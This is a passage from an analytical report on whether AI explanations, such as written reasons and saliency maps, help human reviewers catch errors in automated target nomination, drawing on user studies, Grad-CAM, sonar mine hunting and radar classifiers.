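One possible reason is that people treat a good explanation as a sign of competence. This makes sense with human advisers, who often hesitate or hedge when they are unsure, but a language model can write equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers. Khanna and colleagues describe the effect as an extra weight that people give to the recommended option:

weight = exp(λ × *q*)

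Here *q* is how convincing the explanation is, and λ is how strongly the reader responds to that. If λ × *q* is 0.7, the weight is about 2. In the earlier example, a vehicle with a launcher score of 0.92 and no metal on the radar image had a 59 percent chance of being a launcher. An analyst who doubled the odds because of a well-written explanation would raise that to 74 percent. If the software writes equally convincing explanations for trucks and launchers, the correct weight is 1 and the estimate should stay at 59 percent.

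Khanna and colleagues found direct evidence that people expect more from an adviser that explains itself. Before seeing each recommendation, their students predicted how much it would improve their own answers, and those due to receive an explanation expected it to help slightly more. In the dermatology experiment, written reasons increased people's trust in correct diagnoses even when dermatologists had rated those reasons poor. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. However, persuasive wording is not all that matters, because Marusich and colleagues did not see the most agreement with their extremely persuasive text.

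Explanations may also replace people's own search for evidence. When Bansal and colleagues coded participants' comments on how they used the AI, 138 people mentioned using its explanations, but only 17 said they used them to check its reasoning. Another 29 said they used them to read faster. In the later version of their paper, as Wright quotes it, Lane and colleagues attribute the fall in overrides to people "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

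A third proposed cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Xu and colleagues tested this by asking some people to judge each picture before seeing the AI's diagnosis and showing others the diagnosis first. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its diagnosis first did worse. Maven's users also typically see the machine's box before they judge the vehicle.

Khanna and colleagues' design helps separate these causes, because all their students had studied the case and committed to an answer before the advice appeared. Explanations still increased acceptance of wrong advice, so neither anchoring on the machine's answer nor an initial failure to examine the case can fully account for the effect, although students may have rechecked the case less carefully after reading an explanation. The idea that people take an explanation as a sign of competence fits these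 results best. Asking analysts to record a judgement before they see the nomination would probably reduce errors from anchoring, but a persuasive explanation could still change their minds.

### Experts and exceptions

Expertise seems to offer some protection. Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, who named possible diagnoses for a range of skin conditions. According to MIT IMES, wrong AI advice did not mislead the physicians, and they did best when they saw only the AI's prediction. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, about the same research, is more cautious. It reports that the effect of persuasive explanations falls sharply with clinical training but does not disappear.

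Without the AI, however, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5 percent of the time, so there were few correct diagnoses for wrong advice to change. The non-experts started at about 70 percent accuracy on an easier task with only two possible answers. The comparison therefore exaggerates how much of the difference is due to medical training.

In a 2023 trial published in *JAMA*, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians written patient cases with advice from a deliberately biased model, and found that image explanations did not protect them from its errors. Bansal and colleagues' finding is a stronger criticism of explanations, because an explanation that increases acceptance of errors leaves the reviewer worse off than having no explanation.

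Experts can also adopt a machine's arguments without noticing. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent. At each of four decisions, the agent argued for one of two defensible methods, chosen by coin flip. The specialists followed it 86 percent of the time. When they later justified their choices, 77 percent repeated its arguments, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent.

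Because the agent always gave arguments for its recommendations, the experiment can't show how many specialists would have followed a recommendation without them. The choices also had no wrong answers, so following the agent was not necessarily a mistake. The repeated arguments are still a concern for target review, where a vetter may read an analyst's written justification as a second opinion on the nomination even if the analyst has unknowingly paraphrased the software's argument.

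The clearest evidence in favour of written explanations comes from a study of radiologists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Those who saw a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons for each were not clearly more accurate than those working alone.

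The advice was not equally good in each group, though. GPT-4 got about 80 percent of the cases right when it reasoned step by step and 75 percent when it gave the short answer. If everyone followed the advice, that difference could account for up to five of the 7.2 points. The advantage over the short answer was also not statistically significant once the researchers controlled for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics. The experiment shows that detailed reasons need not harm experts' overall accuracy, but it is weaker evidence that they help experts catch errors.

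Explanations can also make people reject advice more often without making them better at choosing what to reject. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment by Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl in which people read short biographies and an AI predicted whether each one described a teacher or a professor. People overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanation highlighted gendered words such as "he" or "she" than when it highlighted words relevant to the job, but their corrections were no more accurate. They were reacting to reasons that looked suspicious, even though the AI's answer could still be correct.

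Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, found a similar reaction among people playing lenders. They overrode the AI's most profitable recommendation more often when an explanation showed that the AI had penalised female or non-white borrowers. In a second experiment, however, explanations improved accuracy when they complemented information that only the participants had, although participants undervalued the explanations. Similarly, an analyst who knows of a nearby sawmill could take the explanation "cylindrical load" as a reason to suspect logs.

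## When an explanation lets the analyst check the answer

In a few experiments, explanations have made people better at spotting a machine's errors. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that people in those experiments could use the explanation to check for themselves whether the answer was right. They think an explanation that doesn't help with this won't improve decisions, however clearly or accurately it describes the model.

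### A maze and a house price

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. Software reports that a path leads from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person has to either trust the software or solve the maze. If the software also draws its path, the person can check that the line reaches the exit without crossing a wall, which proves the answer right. They compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, where finding a solution may take exponentially long but checking one is quick.

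Suppose software values a flat at $400,000 and explains that the floor area added $90,000 and a busy road took off $25,000. A buyer can confirm that the road is busy, but this doesn't show that $400,000 is the right price. To check that, the buyer would have to value the flat independently or wait for it to sell. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues) cites an experiment on property valuation as one in which people did worse with explanations than without.

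Their own experiment used predictions that are just as hard to check. They asked 300 people to judge from short descriptions whether someone had a high income or whether a defendant would reoffend. The AI was right about 84 percent of the time on income and 69 percent on reoffending. Its predictions helped people judge income, but adding a short rule to explain each prediction made no significant further difference. The rules also didn't make people significantly better at telling the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones. A rule about age and earlier convictions can't show that a particular defendant will reoffend, because that depends partly on events that haven't happened yet.

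Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments. They credit explanations with helping people and AI together outperform either alone in only five of these tasks, and they class all five as verifiable. However, they classified the tasks after the results were known, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

Some explanations let an analyst confirm an answer but not refute it. If the path drawn through a maze crosses a wall, the explanation is wrong, but the maze may still have another path. Similarly, if the "launch tube" cited in an explanation turns out to be a shadow, the vehicle may still be a launcher. An analyst can also confirm every detail of an explanation, such as a logging truck's long chassis, and still accept a wrong label, which is more dangerous in target review.

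Fok and Weld consider verifiability more important than faithfulness for a single decision. Suppose a detector labelled a vehicle as a launcher mainly because of the road junction around it, but the explanation pointed to a raised launching arm behind the cab. The explanation would be unfaithful, but the analyst could still look for the arm.

### The cost of checking

Even when people can check an answer, they may not bother. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspect that many earlier experiments found no benefit because reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. That could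 apply to the law school questions that Bansal and colleagues used.

A simple version of this trade-off is that a check is worthwhile if:

cost of the check < chance the advice is wrong × chance the check reveals it × cost of accepting an error

Suppose an analyst would give up 100 minutes of work to stop one wrong nomination, 8 percent of nominations are wrong, and a check reveals half of the errors. Each check is worth up to 0.08 × 0.5 × 100, or 4 minutes. If an explanation shortens the check from ten minutes to two, the analyst should start checking. But a nomination with a calibrated score of 0.98 has only a 2 percent chance of being wrong. Checking it is worth at most one minute and still takes two, so the analyst would accept the nomination without checking it.

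Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes to test their account in five studies with 731 online participants. Each maze was 10, 25 or 50 squares across and had four possible exits. A simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time named one of the exits. Some participants also saw a line showing the AI's route, which went through a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

In the largest mazes, people who saw the line accepted fewer wrong answers (estimated effect 1.74, 95 percent interval 0.89 to 2.76). If the units are log-odds, as the size of the other estimates suggests, the line cut the odds of accepting a wrong answer by about four fifths. There was no clear difference in the smaller mazes, but for the smallest the interval ran from −1.7 to 2.2, so a large effect in either direction is still possible.

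When the researchers replaced the line with written directions, such as "left, up, right", people accepted more wrong answers than with the line, and about as many as with no explanation. The directions also described a route, but checking them took much more work. In another study, people accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

In one version of the display, the line turned blue where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. But the display could change the colour only because the software could already detect that the route was illegal. A target recognition program that could detect its own errors this way could simply withdraw the nomination.

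The mazes also favoured explanations because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake in its explanation, which is not true of every wrong nomination. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also begun two studies in which the AI answered questions about Wikipedia passages and highlighted its answer in the text. They stopped both studies early because the effects did not appear large, and they suggest that even the longer passages were too easy to skim. Explanations may therefore reduce overreliance only when a task is hard to do but its answer is easy to check.

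### Making people think first

Some designers try to make people think before they accept advice, an approach called cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such methods with 199 online participants. One group made a decision before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their decision. Another waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third saw it only if they clicked a button. For comparison, other participants saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, or worked without the AI.

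The task was to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a photographed meal and choose a replacement for it. The AI identified the right ingredient in 75 percent of the meals.

| | No AI | Explanation at once | Forcing methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: person picked the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: person picked the AI's ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| All meals: person picked the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |

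Forcing prevented some of the errors, but people still did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people without the AI. It also seems to have made people less accurate when the AI was right. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the overall figures imply that on the rest, people picked the right ingredient about 67 percent of the time with forcing and 72 percent with an immediate explanation.

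If forcing had the same effects on 100 nominations, eight of them wrong, it would stop about one more error and discard four or five more real targets. That would be worthwhile if accepting a wrong nomination were more than about three and a half times as bad as discarding a correct one. This estimate is rough, because choosing among ten ingredients differs from accepting or rejecting a nomination.

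The three methods did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show which is best. An analyst with 72 seconds per decision would spend more than 40 percent of that time on a 30-second wait.

People tended to handle wrong advice better with the designs they liked and trusted less, as in the earlier experiment on the fat content of meals. But *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that too much disruption can increase mental load and worsen performance.

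Other results are mixed. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues on predicting diabetes, in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the AI's biasing effect on judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The methods failed most markedly among people who don't enjoy demanding thought. Buçinca and colleagues found that these people gained less from forcing than others did when they had to get both the ingredient and its replacement right, but about as much when only the ingredient counted.

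Software can also present evidence for and against several options without recommending one, so the box on the analyst's screen would have no label. Fok and Weld think this may reduce the influence of the machine's first answer, though it would take more time and effort, and they report no measured benefit. Bansal and colleagues found that two-sided explanations did not significantly improve accuracy, but people in their study could still see which answer the AI preferred. Evidence against a label is most useful if the analyst can check it, for example by looking for the upright stakes that hold logs on a truck.

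### Analysts who counted sedans

One study of intelligence analysts seems to contradict Fok and Weld's theory, because analysts did better with an explanation they could hardly have used to check the answer. *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023), a monograph from the US National Intelligence University, describes the experiment. Hood recruited 75 analysts with a background in imagery, and the 47 who finished averaged about eight years' experience. They counted the four-door sedans in four blurry satellite images, with help from what they believed was an AI.

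Analysts with the plain format saw one number, such as "4". Those with the "high explainability" format saw a table of statistics for six models, with an estimate from each. Hood told them to prefer the model with the lowest values on two measures of fit. In the sample table, the estimates were 7, 4, 26, 8, 6 and 24, and the best-fitting model estimated 4.

Analysts with the table were off by 3.94 cars on average, against 6.06 for those with the single number, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). The test result implies an effect size of about 0.7, which is fairly large. The monograph's appendix gives 3.35, but that figure comes from dividing by standard errors instead of standard deviations.

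The table didn't show which vehicles the software had counted, so an analyst couldn't use it to find a hatchback mistaken for a sedan and would have had to recount the cars to check the total. The statistics also had no real connection to the images. Hood generated the AI's counts at random around the correct number so that neither format would give analysts better advice on average.

Because the analysts with the table did not rely on the AI significantly more, Hood concludes that they worked harder. Their answers were 5.01 cars from the AI's count on average, compared with 6.01 for those without it (p = 0.26). But this distance is a poor measure of reliance, because the AI's counts were scattered around the truth. An analyst who ignored them and counted more accurately would usually end up closer to them too. Hood's measure of engagement, the share of analysts who finished, doesn't suggest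 greater effort either, at 58 percent with the table and 68 percent without.

Analysts who saw six estimates ranging from 4 to 26 might have distrusted the software and counted for themselves. In that case, the benefit came from seeing the models disagree, and a plain list of the estimates might have worked as well. Less careful analysts may also have given up when they saw the table. The difference in completion rates was not significant, but with only 22 people finishing in one group and 25 in the other, a few careless counters could have affected the averages. Hood also had no group without AI, so the single number may have made analysts worse rather than the table making them better.

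A second experiment, in which business analysts and editors counted errors in texts, gives some support to the idea that the table's content was unimportant. When Hood assigned the format, people with the table were off by 3.04 errors and people with the single number by 4.83. When people chose their format, the two groups did about as well as each other, off by 3.46 errors with the table and 3.35 with the single number. Dropout is an even greater problem here, since 89 percent of those with a choice finished, compared with 45 percent of those without one.

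Neither experiment measured how often people rejected wrong advice. An analyst who misses one sedan and includes one hatchback can still get the count right. The results are a good reason to test displays on working analysts, but they don't show that model statistics help anyone reject a wrong nomination.

Hood also tested switching between words and numbers in two experiments, where online participants looked at fake film posters and decided whether to produce the films. An AI called a film's success "likely" in one format and gave it "a 75-percent probability" in the other. The format itself made little difference. But participants who had received useless tips beforehand, and so felt like novices, accepted more recommendations if the format changed after the practice round. In the second experiment, they accepted an average of 4.52 recommendations when the format changed and 3.85 when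 it stayed the same. This is weak evidence about errors, because the "right" answer was only what most other people had chosen. The result is still a reason for caution if a new analyst has to switch between a program that shows "0.92" and another that shows "high".

### Which target claims an analyst can check

Psychologists who study groups call a concept similar to verifiability "demonstrability". In Fok and Weld's summary of this research, one person with the right answer can persuade the whole group if four conditions hold. The group must share a way of describing the problem and have enough information to solve it. The other members must know enough to recognise a correct solution, and the person who has it must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

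These conditions also help to sort the claims that software makes about targets.

| Claim | What would settle it | Can an analyst check it on an image? |
|---|---|---|
| "This is a tracked vehicle" | Whether it has tracks or wheels | Yes, if the image is sharp enough |
| "This vehicle arrived in the past week" | Whether it was there a week ago | Yes, with an earlier image of the place |
| "This tank is a T-72, not a T-90" | Small differences in shape and equipment | Sometimes |
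| "This launcher is real, not a decoy" | What it is made of and whether it works | Rarely |
| "This building is a command post" | Who works there and what they do | Mostly not |

The claim that a vehicle has tracks meets all four conditions if the picture is good. Analysts agree on what a track is, and if the explanation enlarges the lower edge of the vehicle, even a novice could check the claim in seconds. If wheels were visible there, the analyst would see that the claim is wrong. At half a metre per pixel, however, the enlargement would show only a few grey squares, too little detail to tell tracks from wheels.

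The claim about the command post fails because the image doesn't contain enough information. A building's use depends on what people do inside it, just as a person's membership of an armed group depends on their role. The analyst can confirm details cited in an explanation, such as a mast on the roof, four vans outside and a guarded gate. But a hospital, a police station or a telephone exchange may have the same features, and a careful commander would hide the mast.

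A display could list the mast, the vans and the gate as observations and mark "command post" as an inference that the analyst cannot check on the image. Otherwise, an analyst who confirms those three details may feel they have verified the target, even if the building is a hospital.

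## Saliency maps on overhead and sonar imagery

For software that labels images, the most common explanation is a saliency map, an overlay marking the areas that most influenced the output. For the vehicle at the road junction, the map might color the load behind the cab red, the road yellow and the trees blue. The map directs the analyst to part of the image, which helps if a closer look there would show whether the label is right.

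### How Grad-CAM makes a map

*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced the most popular method, which works on convolutional networks. These networks examine a picture with many small filters that each respond to a certain pattern. The strength of a filter's response at each position in the picture forms a grid of numbers called a feature map. Filters in early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and those in later layers respond to larger shapes. Grad-CAM uses the feature maps from the last convolutional layer.

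For each feature map, the software works out how much the logit for the chosen label would rise if the numbers in the map rose slightly. It averages this over all cells to get a weight:

αₖ = (1 ÷ *Z*) × Σ ∂*y* ÷ ∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

Here *y* is the logit for "missile launcher", *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the number in row *i* and column *j* of feature map *k*, and *Z* is the number of cells. The software then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results and replaces negative totals with zero:

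map(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σ αₖ × *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*))

Finally, it stretches the grid to the size of the picture and colours it.

Suppose the vehicle is really a logging truck and the network has only three filters. One responds to long cylinders (weight 0.5), one to road edges (weight 0.2), and one to upright stakes (weight −0.6).

| Part of the picture | Cylinders | Road edges | Stakes | Weighted total | Value on the map |
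|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the load | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Rear of the load | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1.2 | 0 |
| Road junction | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Trees | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The stakes that hold the logs are the best sign that the nomination is wrong, and in this example they lowered the launcher's score. But Grad-CAM drops negative totals, so the rear of the load gets the same colour as the trees. The map therefore omits evidence that an analyst could use to reject the nomination. The software could make a second map for "logging truck", but only if that label is on its list.

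Grad-CAM maps are also coarse. A common type of network reduces an image 224 pixels wide to a grid of 7 by 7 cells, so each cell is 32 pixels wide. At half a metre per pixel, a cell spans 16 metres, and the whole 12-metre vehicle could fit inside it. Detectors often use finer grids, but Grad-CAM may still be too coarse to separate the cab from the load.

Even a sharp map shows which area influenced the output but not how the network interpreted it. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, describes this limit in terms of "where" and "what". One would expect a red patch on the load whether the network had correctly recognised a launch tube or mistaken logs for one.

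### The results of 68 user studies

Müller reviewed 68 studies, nearly all of them experiments, of how saliency maps affect people's performance. Of the 47 that compared maps with no explanation, 26 found some benefit, 14 some cost, and 33 some lack of effect. These groups overlap. A study with a large overall benefit and a small cost in one condition counts once as a benefit and once as a cost, so the figures don't show how much maps help on average. Only about half of the 68 studies reported statistical tests, and only six used experts in the subject of the pictures.

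The effect of saliency maps depended on the task. In some studies, they often helped people judge the AI, for example by predicting its answers or deciding whether it relied on a misleading clue. This help came mainly when the AI was wrong. When people instead had to classify the image themselves with the AI's help, maps seldom improved their answers, and did so only when the AI was right.

Reviewing nominations resembles both kinds of task. Müller concedes that the boundary is blurred, since deciding whether a picture matches a given word and deciding whether to accept an AI's label are "structurally identical". Müller's review classes accepting or rejecting a label as a task about the AI. Maps did better overall on such tasks, but the results for this one were poor. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, maps made people believe that the AI was right even when it was wrong. Maehigashi and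 colleagues found that clear, well-placed maps increased agreement with right and wrong predictions alike. Many written explanations have the same effect.

The finding that maps help people classify pictures only when the AI is right rests on few studies. The most relevant is a 2019 experiment by Sayres and colleagues, in which doctors graded eye photographs for damage from diabetes. With maps, the doctors correctly identified disease more often but also raised more false alarms, as one would expect if the maps had relaxed their criterion for diagnosing it. Most of the other support comes from studies that used maps to teach novices to distinguish similar species.

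Saliency maps also reveal some kinds of error better than others. They helped people notice that a model relied on a misleading clue elsewhere in the picture, but they did not help people understand why a model confused two similar species of fox, probably because the maps for right and wrong answers looked almost the same. In an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, maps also gave people little help when the pictures were unlike anything in the model's training data. A logging truck that a detector labels as a launcher may both resemble a launcher and be missing from the training data, so a saliency map would probably not expose the mistake.

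Adding a saliency map to a confidence score improved performance in some studies, made no difference in others and occasionally made it worse. Cau and colleagues found that people with maps agreed more often with the AI's low-confidence predictions and less often with its high-confidence ones. An analyst who did the same would lose some of the benefit of a reliable confidence score.

### Factory workers and radiologists

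*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments with professionals, which gave a much better result for one group than for the other. In one, 48 Siemens factory workers each inspected 200 pictures of electronic products for defects. They saw a picture of a faultless product for comparison and an AI's quality score from 0 to 100, and some also saw a heat map of where the AI had found signs of a defect. In the other, 113 radiologists each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, with either a score alone or a score and a heat map.

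| | Score only | Score and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Workers: right advice accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Workers: wrong advice accepted | 13.6% | 3.1% |
| Radiologists: right advice accepted | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Radiologists: wrong advice accepted | 42.3% | 49.2% |

With heat maps, the workers accepted more of the right advice and much less of the wrong advice, without taking longer (about five seconds per picture). This is the result one would want in nomination review. However, the published rates are consistent with only about five wrong predictions among the 200 pictures, so the figures for wrong advice are based on very few products.

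A missing component affects one place on a product, so workers with the heat map could check the highlighted spot against the comparison picture, which shows how that place should look. If the AI had reacted to a speck of dust, they could see that at a glance. Workers without the heat map had only a number for the whole picture and had to search for the defect themselves. An analyst already has a box around the vehicle, so a heat map would probably save less searching than it did in the factory.

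The radiologists accepted more of both the correct and the wrong advice. If the changes in the table carried over to 100 nominations, eight of them wrong, the analyst would accept about nine more real targets and 0.5 more wrong nominations. That would be worthwhile unless accepting a wrong nomination were more than 16 times as bad as discarding a real target.

But the radiologists found 90.4 percent of lesions with or without the maps. Their overall accuracy rose because they correctly cleared more of the healthy X-rays, about 77 percent instead of 68. The AI alone cleared about 93 percent of healthy X-rays and missed 29 percent of lesions, so the radiologists gained mainly by accepting its all-clears, a kind of advice that target nomination software doesn't give.

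Misplaced highlights can also do harm. Müller cites another experiment on visual quality control, with simulated explanations, in which people performed worse with misplaced highlights than with no explanation. Misplaced highlights reduced performance more than any other kind of AI error in that experiment.

### Sonar operators hunting mines

The closest military test of saliency maps comes from naval mine hunting. An operator examines detailed synthetic aperture sonar images of the seabed and decides whether an object is a mine or something harmless, such as a rock. ATR software can suggest a label, as it does in nomination review.

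In *AI Explainability and Acceptance*, Richard, Habonneau and colleagues (2024) tested operators with several levels of help, from classifying sonar images unaided to seeing the software's label with a heat map. They had first applied several heat-map methods to a convolutional network for these images and compared the results. According to an earlier paper from the project, *A Deep SAS ATR explainability framework assessment*, they measured how likely the operators were to classify objects correctly and to raise false alarms, how long the operators took, and what they thought of the maps.

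The heat maps did not measurably improve the operators' classifications, and they made the operators slower. Half of the operators still saw some use in them, so a navy that chose its display by asking operators might adopt heat maps anyway.

The researchers started from the premise that mine-warfare crews hardly accept ATR, even though it performs nearly as well as human experts. An explanation meant to win acceptance has a different purpose from one meant to help people reject errors. The team's latest work on explanation methods is *Explainable AI Methods for Underwater Mine Warfare* (2025).

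Designers could reduce the delay by showing a heat map only when the operator asks for one. They could also warn operators when the seabed is complex. ATR on sonar gets rapidly worse over complex seabeds, where strong textures can cause false detections or hide real objects, so Guerneve and two co-authors (2024) developed methods that characterise the seabed during an underwater vehicle's mission. Unlike a heat map on a single object, a warning that the seabed is rippled would give an operator reason to doubt a whole group of detections.

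### Radar classifiers that use the background

Saliency maps have been more useful to the people who build radar classifiers. In a SAR image, a vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark radar shadow behind it, and the surrounding ground is called clutter. In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues trained a network on MSTAR, the collection of radar images of ten vehicle types, and it labelled 98 percent of the test images correctly. They then blacked out the vehicle, the shadow or the clutter, alone and in combination, and ran the network again.

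| What the network could use | All ten types | BTR-70 carrier | T-72 tank | ZSU air defence vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 98% | 100% | 97% | 99% |
| Shadow and clutter | 27% | 29% | 0% | 4% |
| Vehicle and shadow | 33% | 5% | 17% | 99% |
| Vehicle alone | 34% | 6% | 16% | 99% |
| Clutter alone | 23% | 70% | 0% | 4% |

The network recognised the ZSU from the vehicle alone, but it recognised only 6 percent of the BTR-70 armoured carriers that way, compared with 70 percent from the ground around them. Belloni and colleagues attribute this to how the MSTAR dataset was made, because for some vehicles the clutter in the test images resembles that in the training images. A network can therefore learn the field instead of the vehicle and still do very well on the test. If the same carrier moved to a different field, the network might fail to recognise it, or might give its label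 to another vehicle on similar ground.

One can also put a number on each region's share of the accuracy with Shapley values, a method from game theory. Imagine revealing the vehicle, shadow and clutter one at a time. A region's Shapley value is the average gain in accuracy when it appears, over all six possible orders. A completely black picture should score about 10 percent, because there are ten types to guess from. With the overall figures from Belloni and colleagues, clutter then adds 13 points if it appears first, 31 if it follows the vehicle, 11 if it follows the shadow and 65 if it appears last:

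Shapley value of clutter = (2 × 13 + 31 + 11 + 2 × 65) ÷ 6 = 33 points

The same calculation gives 41.5 points for the vehicle and 13.5 for the shadow. Clutter therefore accounts for more than a third of the accuracy above guessing. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) also used Shapley values and found that the shadow had less influence than either the vehicle or the clutter.

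These figures may overstate the reliance on clutter. A vehicle on a black background is unlike anything in the training images, which may itself cause errors. Clutter can also contain real information about the vehicle, because some radar waves bounce between the vehicle and the ground before they return. Belloni and colleagues also suggest that the network may default to "ZIL" when uncertain, which could explain why it labelled 97 percent of the ZIL trucks correctly from clutter alone.

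To see which parts of each vehicle mattered, the researchers rotated all the images of each type so that the vehicles faced the same way. They moved a black square, about 3.3 metres wide on the ground, across the images in steps and recorded how many the network still labelled correctly at each position. For several tanks and carriers, accuracy fell most when the square covered the turret area. For two carriers, the BTR-70 and the BRDM, hiding the vehicle reduced accuracy less than hiding the ground beside it. The result looks like an ordinary saliency map, but it summarises many images, and the researchers needed the correct label for every image to make it.

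Developers can use the same kind of measurement to check whether a fix has worked. *IRASNet* (2024) describes a radar classifier trained to reduce the influence of clutter. Its developers measured the contributions of vehicle, shadow and clutter in their network and in earlier ones, and found that their network relied less on clutter in every dataset they tried.

### Maps that barely change when the model is scrambled

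If a saliency map highlights the ground beside a vehicle, the network may have relied on the ground, or the map may misrepresent what the network used. In *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning*, Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues warn against judging which is true by whether the map looks sensible to an expert. A network can use features that no expert would choose, and an accurate map would highlight them.

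Adebayo and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of saliency maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first replaces a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with random numbers. Everything the network has learned is in its weights, so it no longer recognises anything, and a map that explains its decisions should change. For a very simple model, *f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, the gradient-based explanation is the pair of weights (*w*₁, *w*₂), so it changes whenever they do. The researchers randomised real networks layer by layer, starting with the last, and compared the maps before and after. The second test compares maps from a normally trained network with maps from one trained on shuffled labels.

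Some popular methods failed. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, a sharper variant of Grad-CAM, hardly depended on the network's weights or training data. Plain Grad-CAM passed. The failures are easy to miss because a map that only traces edges can look convincing. An analyst could see a crisp outline of the launcher and take it as proof that the network had recognised the launcher, when a network with random weights would have produced nearly the same outline.

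Later researchers found that the result depends on how the test is run. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that it varies with the scrambling method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes a test on pictures of two objects, with one model trained to name the first object and another to name the second. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. One possible reason for the difference is that almost any map will highlight the object when a picture has only one, in the middle, as in a nomination with one vehicle in the middle of a box.

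A map can also pass the test and still be misleading, because the test shows only that the map depends on the network's weights. A map that highlighted different wrong places for every set of weights would pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the scrambling test to a newer type of network and finds that the maps change a great deal. That result is not enough to support the paper's conclusion that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees".

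Bauer and colleagues therefore recommend several measures: faithfulness (whether the highlighted areas affect the network's performance), robustness (whether similar images get similar maps), complexity (how concise the map is) and randomisation (the scrambling test). They applied such measures to six networks trained on simulated radar images to recognise ten types of military vehicle. The networks labelled 87 to 94 percent of real images correctly. The results of the measures varied across networks and map methods, so a method that works for one radar classifier needs testing again on the next.

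Detectors add another difficulty, because they can report many objects in one picture and each needs its own map. Andres, Martinez-Seras and Laña note that most black-box explanation methods are for classifiers, which give one label per picture. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both of the 2018 tests to detectors. In an experiment by Zhao and Chan that Müller reviewed, people predicted a detector's output more accurately with maps made for a single detected object than with ordinary ones.

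### Auditing a model and judging one nomination

The same saliency map can be useful to a developer auditing a model and nearly useless to an analyst. The developer can look at maps for thousands of images, knows the correct label for each, and can compare the model with others. The analyst has one map for one vehicle and doesn't know the correct label.

Suppose a detector makes 1,000 nominations, each with a calibrated score of 0.92, so that 920 are right and 80 are wrong. Suppose also that the saliency map mainly highlights the background for 20 percent of the right nominations and 40 percent of the wrong ones.

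| | Map mainly on the background | Map mainly on the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Right nominations | 184 | 736 |
| Wrong nominations | 32 | 48 |
| Share that are wrong | 15% | 6% |

The developer can see that errors are more than twice as common when the detector relies on the background, and can retrain it with more varied scenes. For an analyst judging a single nomination, a map showing this reliance lowers the chance that the nomination is right only from 92 to 85 percent. An analyst who rejected every nomination with such a map would stop 32 errors and discard 184 real targets. The background may even have been a good clue, since launchers tend to park in certain places.

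The experiments also support using saliency maps to audit models. In *Grad-CAM*, untrained people used the maps to tell a stronger network from a weaker one even when both gave the same answers. In Müller's review, the most consistent benefits came from tasks in which people looked for bugs or biases in a model, and professional developers described using maps to identify the features a model depended on. *Interpretable AI to identify biases and build trust with end users*, a webinar listed by the Belgian Royal Military Academy, presented saliency maps as one way to check sonar models that classify areas of seabed for mine countermeasures.

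Audits that use saliency maps can miss problems. Balayn and colleagues found that developers sometimes relied on a few examples and stopped looking once they had found one apparent bug. In two studies by Adebayo and colleagues, people who saw saliency maps were less willing to recommend a biased model for sale, but they did not reject it completely.

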